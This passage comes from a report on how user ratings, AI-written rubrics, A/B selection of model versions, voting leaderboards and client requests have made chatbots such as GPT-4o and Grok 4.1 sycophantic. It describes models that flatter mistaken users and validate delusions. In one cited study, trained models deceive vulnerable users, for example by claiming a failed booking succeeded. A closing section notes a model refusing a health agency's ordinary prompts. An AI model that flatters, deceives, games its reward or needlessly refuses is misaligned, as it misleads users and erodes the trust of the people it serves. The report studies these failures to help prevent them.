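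The importance of the question had no consistent effect. The gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5). How strongly human feedback favours agreement evidently depends a lot on who gives it and what they think they are judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest checking preference data for categories where people wrongly favour agreement, and rebalancing it before training. They didn't train a model on the data, so they don't show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

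### Flattery without any ratings

Developers also have language models score answers against a rubric, a set of written criteria that can reward agreement even if no user has asked for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write rubrics for appealing values such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

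Researchers trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 values, with one version that emphasised each value and another that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, against 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The 2.95-point gap exaggerates the effect of an ordinary rubric, because a model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, 2 points below the first group. The researchers had also picked the 20 values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy. When they chose values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

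The gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and by the end it was positive for all 20 values. This growth is more informative than the final size because it shows that training steadily magnified a bias in the rubrics, much as the formula describes for a bias in ratings. A company that wants its chatbot to seem supportive could therefore make it more sycophantic without using any customer data.

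Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect that involves no training. They gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user designed to draw inappropriate agreement. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

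This fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made ChatGPT more sycophantic. This effect can't be compared directly with that of the rubrics, since the researchers used different models, and the invented profiles may be more detailed than what a real product stores.

### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

A preference can also affect training when very few users hold it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used repeated rounds of KTO, the method behind Qwen's Span-KTO, to train a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of the users would reward the model for encouraging harmful wishes, such as returning to drugs. The model learned to encourage those users but still gave everyone else proper advice.

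The formula helps explain why the other 98% didn't outvote them. It applies separately to each prompt, and a prompt includes whatever the conversation reveals about the user. Suppose that 2% of users give encouragement one point more reward than caution, and the rest give it one point less. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, encouragement earns 0.96 points less than caution on average, and training suppresses it. If something in the conversation identifies the 2%, encouragement earns one point more than caution with them, and the majority's ratings don't count against it.

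In another experiment, the model tried to book tickets for users who couldn't see that its booking tool had failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. Although the model had already had safety training, it picked up harmful behaviour within a few rounds of further training. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in more safety training, which improved its scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy.

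The experiments made the vulnerable users easy to spot. Williams and colleagues had a language model write background information implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the other users were independent. Real conversations have weaker clues. The researchers also set up the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the results show what a model can learn from such users but not how many of them exist.

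Later work makes the danger more credible without confirming all of it. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations with Claude, and found real people who kept approving after they had acted on false beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models already adjust to the person they are talking to. Without a user profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, and 14.0% of the time with users who seemed open to it. Neither study shows that training on real users' approval taught a model to pick out vulnerable users. Anthropic's nearly neutral reward model also suggests that a company can prevent much of this by rewarding other things too.

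### When approval training produces flattery

Training a model on users' approval produces flattery when users reward it for agreeing when it shouldn't, the starting model sometimes does so, and no other reward outweighs their approval. How often this happens depends heavily on the subject. Programmers tend to approve of code that works, so training harder on their approval should help. On questions of fact, users may reward a mistake, but a developer can check the answer and reward accuracy too. The result then depends on how much weight each reward gets.

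Flattery is most likely in personal advice, where the model gets only one side of the story, there is often no correct answer to check against, and the user rates the advice before finding out how it turned out. Companies would probably learn more by asking for another rating a week later, since Claude's users rated conversations less favourably once they regretted following its advice. But delayed ratings wouldn't help with users who had come to believe something false and still believed it.

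Before training, a developer can check whether its rewards favor flattery. It can write some answers that agree with mistaken users and others that correct them, score them all with the full mixture of rewards it plans to use, and see which score higher. It should compare the top scores as well as the averages, and look separately at users who seem dependent or closed to disagreement, because an average over everyone could hide the few conversations where flattery scores higher.

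## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what followed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days later. This is the best-documented case of customer feedback apparently changing the values of a commercial model. OpenAI published two explanations within about a week, and journalists later interviewed many of the staff involved. The published accounts mostly agree about the events but differ on how certain the cause is.

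### How the update passed its tests

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. The company picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and tried them on some of ChatGPT's users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day when they used it.

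In training HH, OpenAI had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. It had reason to think the signal would help, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

The offline tests generally looked good too, but they weren't designed to catch flattery. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

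The warnings came from people who had talked to the model. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team noticed the sycophancy even though it wasn't on the official list of things to check. OpenAI launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

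After the update launched, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained that it called them geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Users liked HH in the test, but the public reaction was hostile. One possible explanation is that a single flattering answer is pleasant, but a person who sees twenty screenshots of strangers receiving the same praise notices the pattern. The people who complained were also not a random sample of users, and most users may have gone on liking HH until OpenAI withdrew it. The public reaction is therefore poor evidence that customers in general reject flattery.

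### What OpenAI said about the cause

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's longer post-mortem of May 2 was less definite. Its "early assessment" was that the changes to user feedback, memory and data had each looked beneficial alone but may all have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

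Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward favors a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.25 points, and that each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.10. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.15, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05. Intensive training can turn even a small lead into a strong habit.

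OpenAI didn't publish how much weight it gave each reward signal or describe what the primary one measured. It also didn't report retraining the same model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which would have been the most direct way to find out how much those ratings mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write more confidently that OpenAI's teams found the cause, which was giving too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their sources may have known of internal results, but the article doesn't describe any such experiment. The ratings probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

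The version that OpenAI restored was an update from late March, known internally as GG, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it partly because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding. If GG was already too flattering before OpenAI added the new reward, something besides the ratings must have contributed to the flattery.

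HH was in general use for only a few days, which also limits what it can explain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died, but these conversations continued through the spring and summer. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations. This fault differs from flattery because it can lead a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. OpenAI and some others also say it remains unclear how much the chatbot caused these crises and how many of the people would have become ill anyway.

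### LUPO and the earlier versions of GPT-4o

A training method that OpenAI hadn't mentioned in either explanation may explain the earlier push. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Their full article, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes how this worked.

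ChatGPT showed users two responses side by side, millions of times a day, and recorded which one they chose. OpenAI trained a reward model on these choices and used it for reinforcement learning. Staff called the approach LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". One person who worked on the model described training a language model to copy users' choices, then plugging it into the training algorithm to "max out the score".

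Prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of skills such as science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, where OpenAI had entered one anonymously. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and the company's internal dashboards showed a rise in daily use that one employee described as "like a 'wow' bump".

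Schechner and colleagues add that some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on them for later updates because GPT-4o was so successful with users.

The gap between the two kinds of test suggests that LUPO mainly changed things other than scientific knowledge and reasoning. Those could include flattery, clearer layout, a friendlier tone or better help with everyday jobs such as drafting an email. Users can have good reasons to prefer a model that is no better at physics, so the Journal's account is stronger evidence that customers' choices shaped GPT-4o than that they made it worse.

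It also complicates OpenAI's post-mortem, which called the thumbs reward "additional" without saying which other signals came from users. If LUPO was part of the primary reward, then the signal that limited sycophancy was partly built from customers' preferences. If it was separate, GPT-4o may already have had one reward that favoured users' tastes before OpenAI added another. Either way, users' approval had already been used in GPT-4o's training before April 2025.

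### Promises and a reward against flattery

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it approves releases:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other offline tests and its A/B tests.
- It would treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.
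- It might let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it was changing how it collected and used feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. The second promise most directly addresses April's mistake, because the staff who disliked HH had been right and OpenAI had overruled them based on the numbers. It is also hard for outsiders to check, since the company seldom announces a decision not to release something.

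The first promise had a visible result in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and reported in its system card the model's sycophancy scores and the reward signal used to lower them. That reward resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues later analysed, and both work only as well as the software that detects flattery.

On the offline test for sycophancy, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early live tests, OpenAI scored a random sample of the fast model's responses and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

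The live figures suggest that the improvement wasn't confined to OpenAI's test messages, but the system card gives only the relative fall. A 69% reduction would leave about 3 sycophantic responses in every 1,000 if GPT-4o had produced 10, and 31 if it had produced 100. The card also doesn't specify whether the same grader scored responses in training and testing. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery that this grader detects. The comparison is with the latest GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how much worse HH had been.

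Some outside evidence is consistent with this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to compare the two models in October. The group found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT also found that GPT-5 had improved significantly in simulated crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These studies concern people in distress, so they don't directly test whether GPT-5 is more willing to criticise somebody's essay.

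OpenAI told the Journal that it had also adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. GPT-5 differed from earlier models in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the results are good evidence that a developer can sharply reduce flattery by measuring it and training against it.

### Customers ask for GPT-4o back

OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable", with fewer unnecessary emojis, but users complained that it was cold. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it released GPT-5, and Platformer attributes the huge backlash to both that decision and the new models. One user told Altman on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend". Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

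This let subscribers go back to a model with nearly three times the sycophancy score of the fast model that had replaced it, but it didn't change GPT-5's weights.

OpenAI then worked on safety and popularity at the same time. On October 3 it updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards for people in distress. That same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

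Altman said in mid-October that the company had mitigated the serious mental-health issues, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

The pressure grew when Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena in November. On December 1, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put off work on AI agents and advertising to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Journal reported that the memo's top priority was "better use of user signals", and that the memo cited the top of LM Arena as an example of where OpenAI should be. Altman also wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT use information it has about the user.

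Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call for more of the kind of training that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. The phrase they quote is slightly more ambiguous, since "better" use could include filtering out ratings that reward flattery. But a company that measures success by a public vote has a strong reason to give voters what they like. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, and that this lets it make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

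When OpenAI developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it took into account that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", Fortune (2026) reports. With the newer models, users can choose a base style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although a small group of devoted users had campaigned to keep it and begged Altman not to remove it.

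### Did customers want flattery or warmth?

One reading of these events is that customers pushed OpenAI back towards flattery. The company had made a model that flattered less, but within days it gave subscribers the old one back. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT was worried that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, and two months after that, Altman asked for better use of the signals that had helped make GPT-4o popular.

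Cheng and colleagues found that people often take an agreeable model to be objective, so users could want GPT-4o back without thinking of its behavior as flattery. Some people who missed its warmth may have missed how it agreed with them.

The users who objected to losing GPT-4o may instead have wanted warmth and continuity. They complained about GPT-5's tone and about losing a companion. One user quoted in Fortune wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made it feel real. That user was attached to one particular model and might not have been satisfied by a new one that flattered just as much. Even people with no such attachment could object when a product they had used for a year disappeared overnight. And the loudest complaints about flattery in April had come from ChatGPT's users.

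Warmer wording didn't significantly raise ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but their participants were using the chatbot for the first time. Someone who has talked to the same model every evening for months may care about its manner for reasons that a short experiment can't detect.

Both groups that complained were probably small relative to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that is still 1.2 million people. They may also be more likely than average to pay for ChatGPT, although OpenAI's estimate doesn't cover that.

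The second reading better fits what customers said, though the first fits some of what they got. Customers clearly persuaded OpenAI to restore an old model and make the new ones warmer, but that doesn't mean the new ones agree more often with people who are wrong. OpenAI could settle much of this by running its 2025 sycophancy test on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 at each warmth setting. If the scores stayed near GPT-5's 0.052, customers would have changed only the models' manner, but if they rose towards GPT-4o's 0.145 at the warmer settings, customers would also have brought back some of the old flattery. Warmth and flattery may be hard to separate in practice, since training a model to be warmer can itself make it more agreeable.

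The tone controls also may not change the model's weights. If "friendly" works by adding an instruction to the prompt, choosing it doesn't affect anyone else's chatbot. That would be a safer way to satisfy people who liked GPT-4o than training on their ratings.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's models have changed a great deal since then, and its reporting has changed too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment, but none of their headings mentions sycophancy. Flattery may still affect the results under other headings, such as the mental-health tests, in which simulated users try to get bad answers from the model. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article about OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT less of a yes-man, still relied on the GPT-5 figures from August 2025.

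The GPT-6 Astra card also reports, in its chapter on hallucinations, how the model performs in cases that users flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for two related models, has a section on this too. When a thumbs down is used as a reward signal, the model learns to avoid whatever annoyed the user, including unwelcome truths. Using complaints to find factual errors, as in these cards, can instead work against flattery and make the model more accurate, provided somebody checks whether the user was right.

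OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. It includes a section on "blocker deception", a test that the October card lists among its checks for deceptive interactions with users. Such tests cover an important part of honesty, but a model could pass them and still praise a business plan that leaves out the rent. The 2025 scores can't show whether GPT-6.2 would do this, because it has different weights and went through different training. To compare it with GPT-4o and GPT-5, OpenAI would need to run all three on the same messages with the same grader and disclose how much users' ratings now count in training.

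## Choosing which version to release by what users prefer

Users' opinions can shape a model even if the company keeps them out of the training reward. Suppose a company trains ten versions in slightly different ways, tests them all on customers and releases the one they like best. None of the ten has learned from those customers, but if the more flattering versions tend to do better in the test, the released version will probably flatter more than the average of the ten. OpenAI made this kind of choice when it launched HH on the basis of good A/B results, although it had also trained HH on users' ratings.

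### How selection adds up

This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of single answers. If versions vary in the familiar bell-curve pattern, the expected sycophancy of the winner is

average + ρ × σ × e(n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of sycophancy across versions, and ρ is the correlation between a version's sycophancy and its score with users. The last term, e(n), is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average. As an invented example, suppose the versions wrongly flatter users in 10% of conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and ρ is 0.5.

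| Versions tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e(n) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.51 |
| Expected sycophancy of the winner | 10% | 10.6% | 11.2% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 12.5% |

Choosing among more versions at once increases sycophancy slowly, while repeating the selection increases it much more. If each winner becomes the starting point for ten new versions that vary just as much, five rounds raise sycophancy to about 17.7%. Testing 50 versions in a single round would raise it only to about 12.2%. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, so several rounds within a year is realistic.

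A more accurate A/B test makes the effect stronger. With few users, chance decides much of the result and ρ is small, while a test on millions of people shows more reliably which version they prefer. If users dislike flattery, ρ is negative and choosing the version they prefer reduces flattery.

Selecting a version shapes a model less precisely than training it on a reward. Picking one version out of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits of information about what users want, whereas reinforcement learning can draw on millions of scored responses. Selection could plausibly make a model warmer or more agreeable overall, but it is much less likely to produce a habit as specific as singling out vulnerable users, which Williams and colleagues produced through training.

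### Grok 4.1

In November 2025, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.1, a model that did well with users but badly on sycophancy. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company spent two weeks quietly sending a growing share of real traffic to "preliminary" builds of the model and running blind comparisons. Users preferred Grok 4.1 to the model then in service 64.78% of the time, a large margin equivalent to a lead of about 106 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players.

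xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out the same day. To measure sycophancy, xAI asked factual questions and had the user suggest a wrong answer, for example that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4 had a sycophancy rate of 0.07. The new model's rate was 0.19 when it reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it didn't.

Dishonesty also rose on the MASK test, from 0.43 to 0.49 with reasoning and to 0.46 without. MASK compares a model's statements under pressure to lie with the beliefs it states without that pressure. The test has 1,000 questions, so the rise to 0.46 could easily be chance. The rise to 0.49 is harder to explain by chance, and the tripling of sycophancy is a much larger change than either.

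The evidence doesn't establish that users' preferences made Grok 4.1 sycophantic, because the sycophancy could have come from training, before any user saw the model. xAI trained Grok 4.1 for style, personality and helpfulness, with AI reasoning models as the judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can reward inappropriate agreement when their instructions merely ask for supportiveness. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* also suggests that the push for emotional intelligence may be responsible.

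xAI doesn't say how many builds it tried or whether the votes decided between them. If it had already settled on one design, the comparisons merely confirmed the choice and selected nothing. The two comparisons may not even share a baseline, since the model card uses Grok 4 and the announcement just refers to the previous production model. And users could have preferred Grok 4.1 for good reasons. xAI reports that it made fewer factual errors on real information-seeking requests, and its sample reply to someone grieving for a cat is warmer than the old one without endorsing anything false.

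xAI writes in the model card that it trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and that this worked. That could be true despite the higher sycophancy score if the score would have been even higher without the training, but xAI doesn't give a score from before the training.

The episode does show that a model can become much more sycophantic and still win by a large margin with users. A user who believes that baking soda contains nitrogen won't mark an answer down for agreeing. To find out whether votes contributed to the rise in sycophancy, xAI could compare the build it shipped with the average of the builds it rejected. If they were about equally sycophantic, selecting a build by votes contributed little to the rise.

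### Grok after 4.1

Five months later the score had come down again. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a training penalty in which a language model judged how severe the bad behaviour in a response was, and xAI reduced the reward accordingly. The table combines the results of the two cards. Ranges show the figures for two modes of the same model.

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
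| Sycophancy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 7% | 19–23% | 3–4% |
| Changes its response to suit the user's stated belief | 36% | – | 35–38% |
| Validates a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Dishonesty under pressure | 43% | 46–49% | 27% |
| Cooperates with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Cooperates with misuse when the system prompt encourages it | 16% | 20% | 32% |

The second row comes from a test that xAI built from real conversations. xAI made two versions of a message, such as a question about UFO sightings. One version added that aliens are real and the other that they aren't, and xAI checked whether the two responses differed substantially. In more than a third of cases they did, about the same as for Grok 4. So the penalty seems to have worked on questions with a right answer and on delusions, but not on this test. Some of the differences may be harmless, since a good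 reply can address what the user has said.

Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse less than Grok 4.1 in ordinary chat, but more when the system prompt encouraged it. xAI calls this increase a side effect of following system prompts better. The model card doesn't show whether reducing sycophancy made users like Grok 4.20 less than Grok 4.1.

Later scores look far better but come from different tests. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* defines its sycophancy score of 0.01% as the average drop in accuracy when the user supplies misleading context. Grok 4.6's 0.04% therefore can't be compared directly with Grok 4.20's 0.04, which was a rate of 4% on another test. SpaceXAI also changed how it scores honesty and no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, which probably explains part of the fall from 27% to under 1%.

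SpaceXAI still compared how Grok 4.5 responded to opposing framings of contentious questions, and found bias in 20.4% of cases. The equivalent chapter for Grok 4.6 does not include such a test. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, September 2026) covers refusals and resistance to misuse but gives no figure for sycophancy.

### Voting leaderboards as a target

xAI's announcement also celebrated a public vote. On Arena, the voting site formerly called LM Arena and Chatbot Arena, Grok 4.1 took first place with a lead of 31 points over the best model from any other company. A lead that size means winning about 54% of direct comparisons. Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

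First place on Arena is good publicity, so a company has a reason to test many versions there and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models and found that some companies were doing this. They counted 27 private Meta models on the site shortly before Meta released Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

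Picking the best of many scores helps a company in two ways. First, a version can score higher by luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Second, the versions may really differ. Two variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though the margins of error are wide enough that luck could explain some of that gap too.

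Arena disputed the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues had simulated it, but they report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that in its own simulation luck added only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It also said that the identical copies had scored within the margin of error of each other. They had, but a company that keeps the higher score still benefits from differences within that margin. With margins of about 20 points either way, the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high. More votes reduce this error, and fresh votes after release eventually remove it.

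Luck hardly affects the models' values, because a lucky version is no more flattering than an unlucky one. Real differences between versions create the selection pressure, and Arena defends companies' use of them. Its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". According to The Decoder, the operators also called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Whether they are right depends on what the voters prefer, since selection gives everyone more of it, whether that is clear explanations or being told they are right.

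Companies can also train on conversations from Arena, which shares them with the developers of the unreleased models it tests. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to imitate Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have agreed with the judge.

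### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta tried to please voters by entering an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the rankings, where it reached second place. The version released to the public later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, they said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like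 me what to do*.

When Arena adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth. Much of the gap to 32nd place must therefore have another cause, which could be tone, agreeableness or better answers. Scores in the middle of the table were close together, so a gap of 30 places is smaller than it sounds.

The episode is good evidence that a company can tune a model to voters' tastes, but not that voters changed the values of the model people used, because Meta released a different one.

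Arena has since closed that gap. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena treats the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. A company that offers a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena also lists the models it has retired.

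But Arena still lets companies test several versions in private, with no fixed limit, and shares the results only with them. Singh and colleagues had wanted a limit, perhaps three versions at a time, and publication of every score. The new rules address lucky scores and the switching of models after testing, so the rankings are probably fairer. The rules don't reduce the pressure to choose what voters like, and if anything they add to it, because a company that follows them has to give its customers the version that won.

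### The GPT-5 router

Users' preferences can also influence which of the models already in service answers a request. GPT-5's router, which chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, learned partly from its users' preferences and partly from whether answers were correct.

The effect on sycophancy was probably small at launch. The two models had similar scores on OpenAI's sycophancy test, so moving requests between them at random would have made little difference. But a router trained on preferences doesn't choose at random. Suppose each model flatters users in 5% of conversations, and never in the same ones. A router that always picked the more flattering answer would flatter users in 10% of them.

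Nothing suggests that OpenAI's router learned to do this. People switch models for many reasons, such as wanting a more careful answer or getting tired of waiting, and the reward for correct answers should help wherever somebody can check them. But OpenAI's published scores are for the separate models, so they can't reveal a bias in how the router chooses between them. Detecting one would require testing the models through the router.

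### Tests that could stop a release

A company can limit selection by refusing to ship any version that fails a test for sycophancy. In the numerical example, a limit of 11% would hold no matter how many versions the company tried or how many rounds it ran. The test has to be good, because repeated selection will otherwise favour versions whose flattery the test misses. Grok 4.20 would have looked like a clear success if xAI had run only the test with wrong answers.

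The limit also has to be strict. xAI's risk framework of August 2025 set a dishonesty threshold of 50%. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. xAI explained that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. In November, Grok 4.1 with reasoning scored 49%, so it would have passed by one point. SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5's honesty score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

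Measurements taken weeks later could catch problems that users don't notice at the time. A company might keep a random group of customers on the old version for two or three months and compare them with everyone else. Comparing retention could easily favour the more flattering version, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest. Delayed ratings of the chatbot's advice would be slower and more expensive to collect, but harder to raise by flattering users.

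There is little public evidence that any of this has stopped a release. Despite its promises after April 2025, OpenAI hasn't identified a version it held back because the model flattered users, though it may have rejected some without saying so.

Nie and colleagues' rule of treating a very high win rate as a warning comes closest to a published example. It helps catch versions that users turn out to dislike, but it wouldn't have caught HH, which did well with users in its live test.

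## What business and government clients ask for

A customer can change a model by asking the developer to change it, even without rating an answer or sharing a conversation. Suppose an insurer complains that a model won't summarise medical claims that mention an overdose. To act on the complaint, the developer writes or collects similar requests, decides which ones the model should answer, and turns them into a test. It then trains the next version on good answers, or rewards the model for giving them, and uses the test to check whether the problem has gone. If the developer does this to its general model, the insurer's complaint changes the answers everybody gets.

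Outsiders seldom see these requests, because clients make them privately, for example by complaining to an account manager. Much of the evidence comes from launch announcements, which developers write to promote their products. The rest comes largely from Anthropic's lawsuits against the American military, in which both sides had to describe their dealings to a judge.

### Complaints about needless refusals

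Refusals cause more trouble for a business than for someone chatting at home. The person at home can rephrase the question, but a refusal inside an insurer's software leaves the summary blank.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency, was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The order doesn't describe the technical fix, which could have been a change of permissions or of model, so it doesn't show that the general model's weights changed.

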